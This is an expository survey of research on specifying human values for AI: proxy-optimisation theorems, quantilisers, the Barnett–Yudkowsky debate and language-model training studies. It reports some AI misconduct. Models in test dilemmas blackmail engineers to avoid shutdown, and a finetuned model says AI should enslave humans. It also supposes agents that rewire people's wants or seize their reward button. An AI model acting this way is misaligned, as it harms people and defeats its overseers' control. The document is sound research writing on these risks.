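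Oesterheld's specification is more vulnerable. His approximately rational chooser excludes anti-rational accounts, and indifference fits a brain as badly as it fit the block of dead cells. That leaves the account on which a structure's goal is to be exactly as it is. With the earlier figures of 2,000 bits for physics and 500 for a place in the universe, the goal "these cells should hold exactly what physics puts there" takes about 2,500 bits to describe, and a chooser with that goal would pick a person's exact structure with near certainty. The goal that she be healthy leaves most details of her body open. If there are 10,000 bits of such detail, all equally good for her health, the likelihood of her exact structure is at most 2^-10,000. Health therefore loses however short its description is, and under the specification every brain would be perfectly satisfied by existing.

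Mindermann and Armstrong don't think the situation is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. If researchers could find a small set of such assumptions, they might be able to learn the rest from data.

An AI can act on a wrong account of a person's values even if it gives that account only a small probability. In the preprint's example, an AI can change what a person pursues. It is 99% sure that her real wants would stay the same after the change, and gives a 1% chance to the view that she would then truly want whatever she pursued. Leaving her alone is worth 0.6 on either view. Rewiring her to pursue something trivially easy is worth 0.598 by her present wants and 1 by the new ones, so its expected value is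 0.99 × 0.598 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.602. The AI rewires her because this is higher than 0.6.

### Proxies that leave something out

An agent with imperfectly inferred values optimises a proxy, a value function that resembles the true one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study proxies that omit some of the things people care about. In their model, a state of the world has L attributes. People's utility rises with each attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs among them. A robot maximises a proxy that depends on fewer than L of these attributes.

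One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes. No attribute can fall below 0, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a utility of 16. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Optimising the proxy raises utility at first, and utility could reach 20, with 5 units of each attribute. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are each at 7.07 and the other two are at 0, which leaves a utility of 14.1.

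Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there, because otherwise the robot could give up a little more of that attribute to gain something the proxy counts. For their main theorem, they assume that moving far enough in any direction always makes the state either impossible or undesirable, a condition they call compactness. Optimising the proxy then eventually pushes people's utility below any given level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

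Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), finds this condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the attributes may not be able to fall far enough to do harm. Suppose people care equally about happiness x and beauty y, neither can be negative, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Maximising happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, which is worse than starting with 3 of each but better than starting with 2 of each. The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound, including bounded functions like Kosoy's, although optimising a proxy can harm people with bounded utilities too. Neth's alternative starts by assuming that none of the best achievable states has all the omitted features at their minimum. If so, a robot that fully optimises the proxy never reaches any of them.

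Neth also objects that a proxy can be simpler than the true utility function and still depend on every attribute. Someone who doesn't know how to weigh x against y might simply add them. In Neth's example, true utility is 2x + y and the best possible state is worth about 10.2. Maximising x + y reaches a state worth about 10.0, while maximising y alone reaches one worth only 4.25. So a proxy with the wrong weights may lose very little value, even where omitting an attribute loses more than half of it. In general, the possible loss from wrong weights depends on which trade-offs are possible.

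### Proxies that pass a strict test

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that optimises the world for a value function g, which researchers can guarantee is close to the human value function f by some test. The paper examines whether a disastrous g could pass that test.

They define an optimiser as any rule that takes a target g, an initial probability distribution over states of the world and a level of power k, and returns a new distribution. With no power, nothing changes. As power increases, the expected value of g never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability is on states where g is close to its maximum. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies the probability p(x) of each state by an exponential factor and rescales:

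$$\Omega_k(g,p)(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}$$

A proxy is catastrophic if every optimiser, from every initial distribution, drives the expected human value to its minimum as power grows. It is η-catastrophic if they all eventually drive it to η or below. The definition is demanding because a proxy that has this effect under most optimisers but not all does not count.

In their railway example, an agent sets two switches as two trains approach a junction. People prefer that both trains go straight and would accept one turning, but the trains crash if both turn. The agent's values match people's in three of the four states. The last three columns show what a Boltzmann optimiser does if all four states start equally likely.

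| Trains | Human value | Agent's value | Probability, k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 25% | 23% | 4% |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 17% | 0.2% |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 25% | 31% | 70% |

The expected human value falls from 0.50 to 0.49 and then to 0.26, and approaches 0 as k rises further. If the agent had the human values, the expected human value would be 0.87 at k = 10.

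The railway illustrates a theorem about any finite set X of states with values between 0 and 1. The researchers' test allows g to differ from f in at most a fraction β of the states. If people do not value all states equally and no state is perfect, meaning worth exactly 1, then a catastrophic proxy can pass the test if and only if

$$\beta\ge\frac{1}{|X|}$$

Below that rate, no disagreement is allowed, so only f itself passes the test. At that rate, g can match f on every state except the worst one and assign that state a 1. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 possible settings, so a proxy that is wrong about only one in a million can still be catastrophic.

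Perfect states make people safer, because a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about all of them as well as the worst state. If people assign at least three different values and m states are perfect, the threshold rises to (m + 1)/|X|. With 99 perfect states out of 1,000, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about at least a tenth of all states.

In a continuous world, even the strictest test of this kind fails. Cross and colleagues represent the world as n numbers between 0 and 1, and require value functions to be continuous and to reach both 0 and 1. The test samples states from a probability density and limits how often f and the proxy g differ by more than some tolerance. For every f, every tolerance above zero and every permitted failure rate above zero, some catastrophic g passes. This g is roughly a copy of f with a spike at the worst state, thin enough that the test almost never samples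 it.

The test would be much more useful if it covered every state, because if g is within α of f everywhere, the state that g ranks highest is at most 2α worse for people than the best one. But an agent with an incomputable specification usually has no such guarantee. Its estimates may be nearly right for most actions and far too high for a few whose calculations have not converged. If it searches through a million actions for the highest estimate, it is likely to find one of those few.

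Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that depend on all the attributes people care about, as Neth recommended. These proxies rise with every attribute but may make different trade-offs between them than people do. The Pareto frontier of the set of possible combinations of attributes consists of those in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If the set is bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists if and only if people value some point on the frontier at η or less. For example, a restaurant's agent might have a proxy that rises with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and still choose the greatest possible number of meals with no satisfaction.

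In Neth's example, which weights happiness and beauty equally, the worst points on the frontier are worth about 4.25 and the best about 6.6. A proxy that values both can therefore never lead to the state with neither. Optimizing such a proxy can drive human value to its minimum only if the set of possibilities is unusual and contains a point that is neither better nor worse in every respect than any other. Including every attribute in the proxy thus gives real protection. Such a proxy may also have to be very contrived to reach the worst point on the frontier.

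These theorems all prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues call the spiked proxy "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe would require a prior over the value functions that training might produce. Cross and colleagues suggest a simplicity prior, because training seems to produce simple functions more often, but the choice of universal machine can make the probability of any given function almost arbitrarily large or small.

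A catastrophic proxy g can also have a short description given the true values f. Changing f to give the worst state a value of 1 might add 50 bits to a definition of human values, and reversing every value would add fewer. So neither a low conditional Kolmogorov complexity K(g|f) nor agreement with f in nearly every state is evidence that g is safe to optimise.

Whether optimising an imperfect proxy does harm depends partly on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a proxy that equals the true value plus a random error. If both follow normal distributions with the same spread, an option that scores 10 units above average on the proxy has an expected true value 5 units above average, so choosing options with higher scores continues to improve the expected result. If very large errors are much more common than a normal distribution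 implies, extreme scores can come mostly from error, and harder optimisation may reduce the true value. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that optimisation tends to remain useful when extreme true values are more common than extreme errors.

A small error in a reward function can do serious harm even when it isn't contrived. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent receives a large reward M for reaching its goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy reward also gives M/20 per step for staying in a state that is only a means to the goal. If the wait lasts 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal yields an average of about M/1,000 per step, which is less than M/20, so the agent stays in the means state forever.

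### How much information agreement takes

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how many bits about their true preferences people would have to give a very capable agent to make its proxy safe. In the simplest case they treat, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the agent can bring about only some outcomes, which its designers can't predict. The number of bits is at least

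$$\frac{1}{p_{att}}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{s}+(1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-s}\right]$$

Here s is the share of outcomes that are safe, V is the required probability of a safe result, and p_att is the probability that the agent can achieve any given outcome. If one outcome in a thousand is safe and V is one half, the bracketed term is about 4 bits. If only one outcome in a million is achievable, the total is about 4 million bits, because most of the safe outcomes that people could describe would be impossible to achieve. For an agent that manages a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that the total could reach millions or billions of terabytes.

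This result assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Such values have no short description, so the theorem assumes an extreme form of the complexity-of-value thesis. If human values had a 100,000-bit definition, people could transmit it exactly and no agent would need more bits. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which similar outcomes have the same value. They expect the number of bits needed to remain very large, since similar outcomes are often possible or impossible together. But they still assume that the values of different groups of similar outcomes are unrelated, whereas a rule such as "suffering is bad" applies to very different outcomes.

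Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, measures the cost of agreement as communication. N agents, some human and some artificial, have to agree on M objectives. For each objective, their expectations must come within ε of one another with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Nayebi constructs objectives for which any method of reaching agreement takes on the order of

$$M N^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

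bits, even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. With ε at 0.01 and δ at 0.1, a person and an AI need about 5.5 bits per objective. A million objectives would then take less than a megabyte. But if every combination of 100 yes-or-no circumstances needed its own objective, there would be about 10^30 of them, and no amount of computing power would make the conversation feasible.

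The dependence on M seems right for unrelated objectives, but the factor N² looks too high. Nayebi's proof adds up the bits that each pair of agents needs, although one message can supply bits to many pairs. In the proof's example, every agent has a number and all need to know the sum, which they could work out by passing a running total along a chain. The bound is also for the worst case, and objectives that followed from a short shared definition could take far fewer bits.

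Nayebi also proves that agreement is always possible. For two agents and one objective, the number of messages that guarantees it grows in proportion to the number of possible states. A task with 50 yes-or-no features has about 10^15 states. Agents that start with the same prior can reach agreement with fewer messages, but people and AI systems can't count on sharing one.

### Optimising less

All the disasters in these models require powerful optimisation, so one remedy is to limit it. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits people provide, optimising some proxy to some low level does better than the best policy chosen without any information. This holds as long as the policies tied for best are not all equally good in reality. They call the result Goldilocks' Law. Like the theorems about catastrophic proxies, it is an existence result and does not show how to find the proxy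 or the level of optimisation.

People can also correct the proxy as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest choosing the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. In the recommendation system, those are revenue and engagement at first. Once all four attributes are near 5, no further trade is worthwhile and people can switch the robot off. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and lets them change its goal.

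A quantiliser limits optimisation without continuous supervision. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces the idea. Jessica Taylor developed it for cases where a utility function omits things people care about. For example, an agent told only to make money on the stock market might do so even if that causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a trusted person might take. It ranks the actions by its utility function and picks one at random from the top fraction q (the best 1% if q = 0.01), in proportion to their original probabilities.

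No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If the trusted person would cause a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 would cause one at most once in 10,000, even if its utility function ranks that disaster above everything else. A maximiser with the same utility function would choose the disaster every time it was available. *When to use quantilization* explains Taylor's proof that quantilising achieves the highest score on the agent's own utility function under a fixed limit on how much more likely any action can become.

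Cross and colleagues recommend quantilising, which would make many of the proxies they construct far less dangerous. Suppose a proxy for the railway with 20 switches is wrong about one setting, a crash that it ranks first. If the base distribution gives every setting equal probability, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks that crash about once in 10,500 decisions. With two switches and four settings, however, even a quantiliser with q = 0.25 picks the crash every time, because the crash makes up the whole top quarter of the base distribution.

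Small risks also add up. If each decision independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, an agent that makes 10,000 decisions has a 63% chance of causing at least one. A quantiliser is also unlikely to find a brilliant plan that the trusted person would think of once in 10^30 tries. It doesn't correct mistakes about causes either. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain, and picking at random among the best umbrellas would not correct that mistake.

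For an agent guided by an incomputable specification, the most useful property of the limit 1/q is that it doesn't depend on the utility function. Even if the agent's estimates are far from settled and it doesn't know how far, its actions are on average at most 1/q times as dangerous as those of the base distribution. The estimates do affect whether its actions are better than those of the base distribution.

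## Evidence from language models on how values can be specified

Limiting optimisation makes a flawed specification less dangerous, but designers still want a better one. Language models may already contain much of the information needed for it. A language model is trained to predict text that people have written, then trained further to follow instructions as an assistant. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, therefore reflect an enormous amount of writing about what is good and bad.

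### Barnett's argument

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4 represented progress on what Yudkowsky had called the value identification problem, because it gave sensible answers to most ethical questions and usually did what people meant even when their words allowed something else. In Barnett's version, the problem is to write an explicit function that rates outcomes about as reliably as an ordinary person does. He expected that designers would soon be able to use a language model as that function by describing an outcome to it and asking whether the outcome was good.

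He distinguished this from understanding human values. A machine could understand them perfectly and still give false answers or none, which would leave its designers without a usable function. Anyone could get GPT-4's judgements by asking. Barnett argued that researchers at MIRI had expected trouble both in specifying values and in getting an AI to pursue them, and that they should now expect less trouble in specifying them. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that the rest of the problem was easy.

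### Understanding and caring

In the comments on the post, Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He argued that complexity matters because designers have to get something complicated into an AI's preferences, and nobody has a reliable way to put anything there. He compared building a better predictive model to putting better ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, since neither addresses the main obstacle.

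Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, admitted that neither of them had predicted AI systems would be so good with language so early, but he asked how those skills would make a superintelligence safer. One commenter suggested making systems reason in written language so that people could read it. Bensinger asked whether this would solve a major part of the problem.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, replied that the hard part had always been supplying concepts that stay good when a powerful agent optimises for them, rather than knowing what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He didn't think people could supply such concepts directly either. Barnett answered that GPT-4 could nearly match whatever ordinary people can do. Soares allowed that careful people could supply the concepts indirectly, by pointing to a process that works out what is worth wanting. As a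 test, he predicted that upcoming models trained only on text from before 1990 would not come up with a proposal like Christiano's.

Other commenters doubted that predicting preferences differs so much from having them in a system like GPT-4, which is useful because it turns its predictions into answers. One thought that current models do care about people's preferences, and that the open question is whether powerful ones would care robustly. For that, powerful models would need to have no competing goals, generalise correctly, and keep doing so under much stronger optimisation. He said he would become more optimistic if somebody built a model that users couldn't trick into breaking its rules, even without extra filters on its inputs or outputs.

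### What the early texts claimed

The texts that Barnett quotes partly support him on the historical question. MIRI's technical agenda called it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's full intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks. In a 2016 paper, Soares wrote that "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." In a talk the next year, he used a scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. The first difficulty Soares named was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cares about. These passages are about specifying values as well as making a machine care about them.

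But the same texts say that understanding isn't enough. The technical agenda points out that people know natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. The abstract of Soares's 2016 paper warns that a machine could understand its designers' intentions without acting on them. Yudkowsky and his colleagues were making this distinction before GPT-4 appeared.

GPT-4 also falls short of the function they wanted, which the online encyclopedia Arbital describes as taking a complete physical description of the universe and returning its true value. A language model rates a description in words, which someone has to write and which may leave out whatever makes the outcome bad. In 2010 Yudkowsky approved of a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English," but machines learned to understand sentences well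 before they could do anything of the kind. Designers can therefore use that ability while they are still working on the specification.

### Counting bits relative to a trained model

One participant restated the dispute between Yudkowsky and Barnett in terms of bits of information, and Barnett accepted the summary as reasonably accurate. In this summary, Yudkowsky holds that human values are a small target that an AI's preferences won't hit by chance, while Barnett holds that a few lines of code that ask GPT what is good now pick out roughly the right target. The conditional Kolmogorov complexity K(values | trained model) may be small even if K(values) is as large as ever.

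Someone objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short program, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Defenders replied that a stranger is slow and doesn't know the context, while a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision. The objection still holds against any argument from length alone, because how good a short instruction is depends on who or what answers it.

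Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured lengths of this kind for ordinary tasks. They define the complexity of a task T, given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program P that scores at least δ on the task with the model's help:

$$C(T_\delta\,|\,\theta)=\min\{\,l(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\,\}$$

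This quantity is incomputable, like Kolmogorov complexity, so they searched for short programs in several ways. Some programs contained a prompt, some contained training examples compressed using the model, and others contained an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues studied three models that, without adaptation, solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. A program of 3,992 bits raised the score of a model with 7 billion weights from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard measure of translation quality. Training on text had made these gains possible. The best mathematics score they could get was 67.6% from the 7-billion-weight model and 1.1% from a copy with random weights.

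The developers' later training shortened the programs further. Before that training, the 7-billion-weight model needed about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score, and afterwards anything beyond 10,000 bits made little difference. This may be partly because the later training included practice problems for the same test.

None of these tasks involves moral judgement, but they show how much a trained model can shorten the description of a complicated skill. The lengths are only upper bounds, and they don't count the model itself. The largest model has 32 billion weights, which take 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each, more than 80 times the size of the human genome. An upper bound on K(values) that includes the weights is therefore much looser than the one from the genome.

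A short instruction may also describe the wrong thing. "Ask the model whether this is good" takes under 300 bits, but it describes the model's judgements. Suppose that people, after careful thought, would disagree with the model in 5% of a million cases. Recording where they disagree takes about 0.29 bits per case, or 286,000 bits in total, unless the disagreements follow a pattern. Correcting the last 5% could therefore take nearly a thousand times as many bits as the instruction itself. If values are fragile, designers can't count on being able to leave those corrections out.

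Another commenter argued that low conditional complexity is not reassuring by itself, because a better model makes every goal easier to specify, including bad ones, and only relative complexity matters. To illustrate with numbers the commenter did not give, suppose "what is good for people" takes 40 bits to pick out in one model and "what people will rate highly" takes 30. If a better model reduces these to 25 and 15, the gap is still 10 bits, so a simplicity prior still favours the second goal by 1,024 to 1. A training process biased towards simple goals would be as likely as before to produce the wrong one.

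### Compressing preferences into principles

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, try to describe real preferences with a short list of principles in plain English. Their data are pairs of answers, with a record of which answer someone preferred, and they look for the list that lets a language model reproduce as many of these choices as possible. A model first proposes principles to explain individual choices. The algorithm then groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests how well each predicts the recorded choices, and selects the best.

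Findeis and colleagues first generated 30 choices from three arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The algorithm often found principles close to these rules. They then used 648 pairs that people had judged. OpenAI's GPT-4o already agreed with most of those judgements, so they reversed them all to test whether the principles could override the model's own preferences. They used half of the pairs to find principles and the other half to test them. GPT-4o matched 34% of the reversed judgements without the principles and 61% with them. In a smaller run, the older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with principles that GPT-4o had written, so the same text can be a usable specification for one model but not for another.

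Findeis and colleagues call their principles a lossy compression, and different lists of principles can fit the same data. Recording the 324 test choices directly takes 324 bits. With principles that predict 61% of the choices, recording the exceptions takes about 313 bits. The 11 bits saved are fewer than it takes to write down one short principle. At the same accuracy, a 500-bit list would shorten the total description only if it covered more than about 14,000 choices.

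A much shorter description, telling GPT-4o to pick the answer it would otherwise reject, would have done better. GPT-4o's own judgement matched 34% of the reversed choices, so the opposite choices should have matched about 66%. The description can be this short because the model already has a concept of a better answer, and reversing it takes only one bit.

### Small updates with broad effects

Training can cause a similar reversal by accident. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, so the model seems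 to have learned something about the assistant's intentions.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same kind of broad change later that year with a rank-one adapter, which alters one layer of a network using only two lists of numbers. For a layer with 14,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs, the lists contain 19,000 numbers, or about 300,000 bits at 16 bits each. The adapter's size is an upper bound on the information needed to make that model behave badly, as the length of a short prompt is for making it behave well.

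Jiaming Ji and colleagues explain the weakness of such updates by treating training as data compression. If a model has learned to compress a huge collection of text and a small set of examples of good conduct, training it on new data degrades its fit to the small set much faster than its fit to the large one. Removing a specification may therefore take few bits if adding it did.

### A written constitution

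In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a detailed plain-English specification of the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models, several of which are credited as contributors. *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), a podcast episode about how Anthropic uses the document in training, puts its length at 20,000 words. At six characters a word and eight bits a character, that is about 960,000 bits before compression.

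Much of the document explains why Claude should act in certain ways and advises it on difficult trade-offs, such as balancing honesty with compassion. A computer without a trained model couldn't interpret the word "compassion", so the document is a specification only relative to a reader that already has the concept. Anthropic treats the document as the final authority on how Claude should behave, but Claude's actual behaviour depends on its weights, and only tests can show how closely training has made that behaviour match the document.

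In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training models to avoid such actions. Clauday's summary, *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, gives the main figures. Training on good responses to such dilemmas reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and to 3% when the responses also included ethical reasoning. Training on 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on 85 million tokens that imitated the test.

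Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, which together reduced misbehaviour on the dilemmas by more than a factor of three. Training directly on imitations of the test was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell close to zero after such training, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Reasons seem to carry over to new cases better than examples do, as one would expect if they point to concepts the model already has.

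### Specifications that a program could check

A constitution in English leaves its reader to decide what counts as following it. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) instead considers formal specifications, defining one as a program that examines any other program and reports whether it meets the specification. The paper mentions a conjecture that many tasks, perhaps including translation and content recommendation, have no formal specification shorter than a million lines of code, which would be 40 megabytes at 40 characters a line. For comparison, it cites the European Union's AI Act, which is 144 pages long and still far from formal.

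The conjecture is plausible but hard to test, because a proof would need a lower limit on Kolmogorov complexity. The definition is also very demanding, because the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For most tasks, then, no such checker would exist, however long, and designers would have to restrict which programs the checker examines. Neither point conflicts with Barnett's argument, since a task could need a million lines from scratch but only a few hundred bits given a trained model.

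El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend specifying how to make decisions when nobody can specify the right decision. Societies have written rules about who decides punishments and how those rules can change, without ever listing the correct punishment for every crime. One of the paper's examples is WeBuildAI, a system for allocating donated food. Donors, recipients, volunteers and the charity that runs the system each have a say, either by writing down their preferences or by letting the software learn a model of those preferences. People can inspect and correct this indirect specification while it is in use.

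### Unfamiliar situations and strong optimisation

Tests of language models mostly use situations that people thought of in advance. An agent that maximises a model's ratings may search far beyond these. Suppose a model gives its highest rating to a terrible outcome once in 100,000 cases. A test on 1,000 random cases has a 99% chance of missing this error, but an agent that considers a million random outcomes will find about ten such errors. Good results on ordinary cases therefore can't rule out the catastrophic proxies that theorists have constructed. Barnett accepts that optimising a human-level specification to the extreme could have strange results, and thinks that superintelligent systems would also need better supervision.

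David Krueger argued in the same discussion that an AI with slightly wrong values might be safe as a chatbot but dangerous as a robot, because a robot has many more ways to exploit the difference between its values and ours. Another commenter, Linch, expected a system that handles values well in text to do nearly as well elsewhere. Experiments with chatbots alone can't settle which of them is right.

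Yudkowsky later raised another problem, that any function an agent maximises has to exist somewhere in the physical world. If the function is a person pressing a button, a powerful agent could drug the person or seize the button. Barnett was more optimistic that supervisors could stay in control, partly because judging a result tends to be easier than producing it.

A language model might also help an agent follow an incomputable specification, for example by guessing what the people in Christiano's imagined process would decide. Ordinary moral questions are a poor test of such guesses. Soares warned that small errors in how a model represents human reflection could compound into very different ends. If a model reproduced each step of someone's reflection with 99.9% reliability, and one wrong step was enough to change the result, it would get 1,000 steps right only 37% of the time. Nobody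 could run the real process to check the model's answer.
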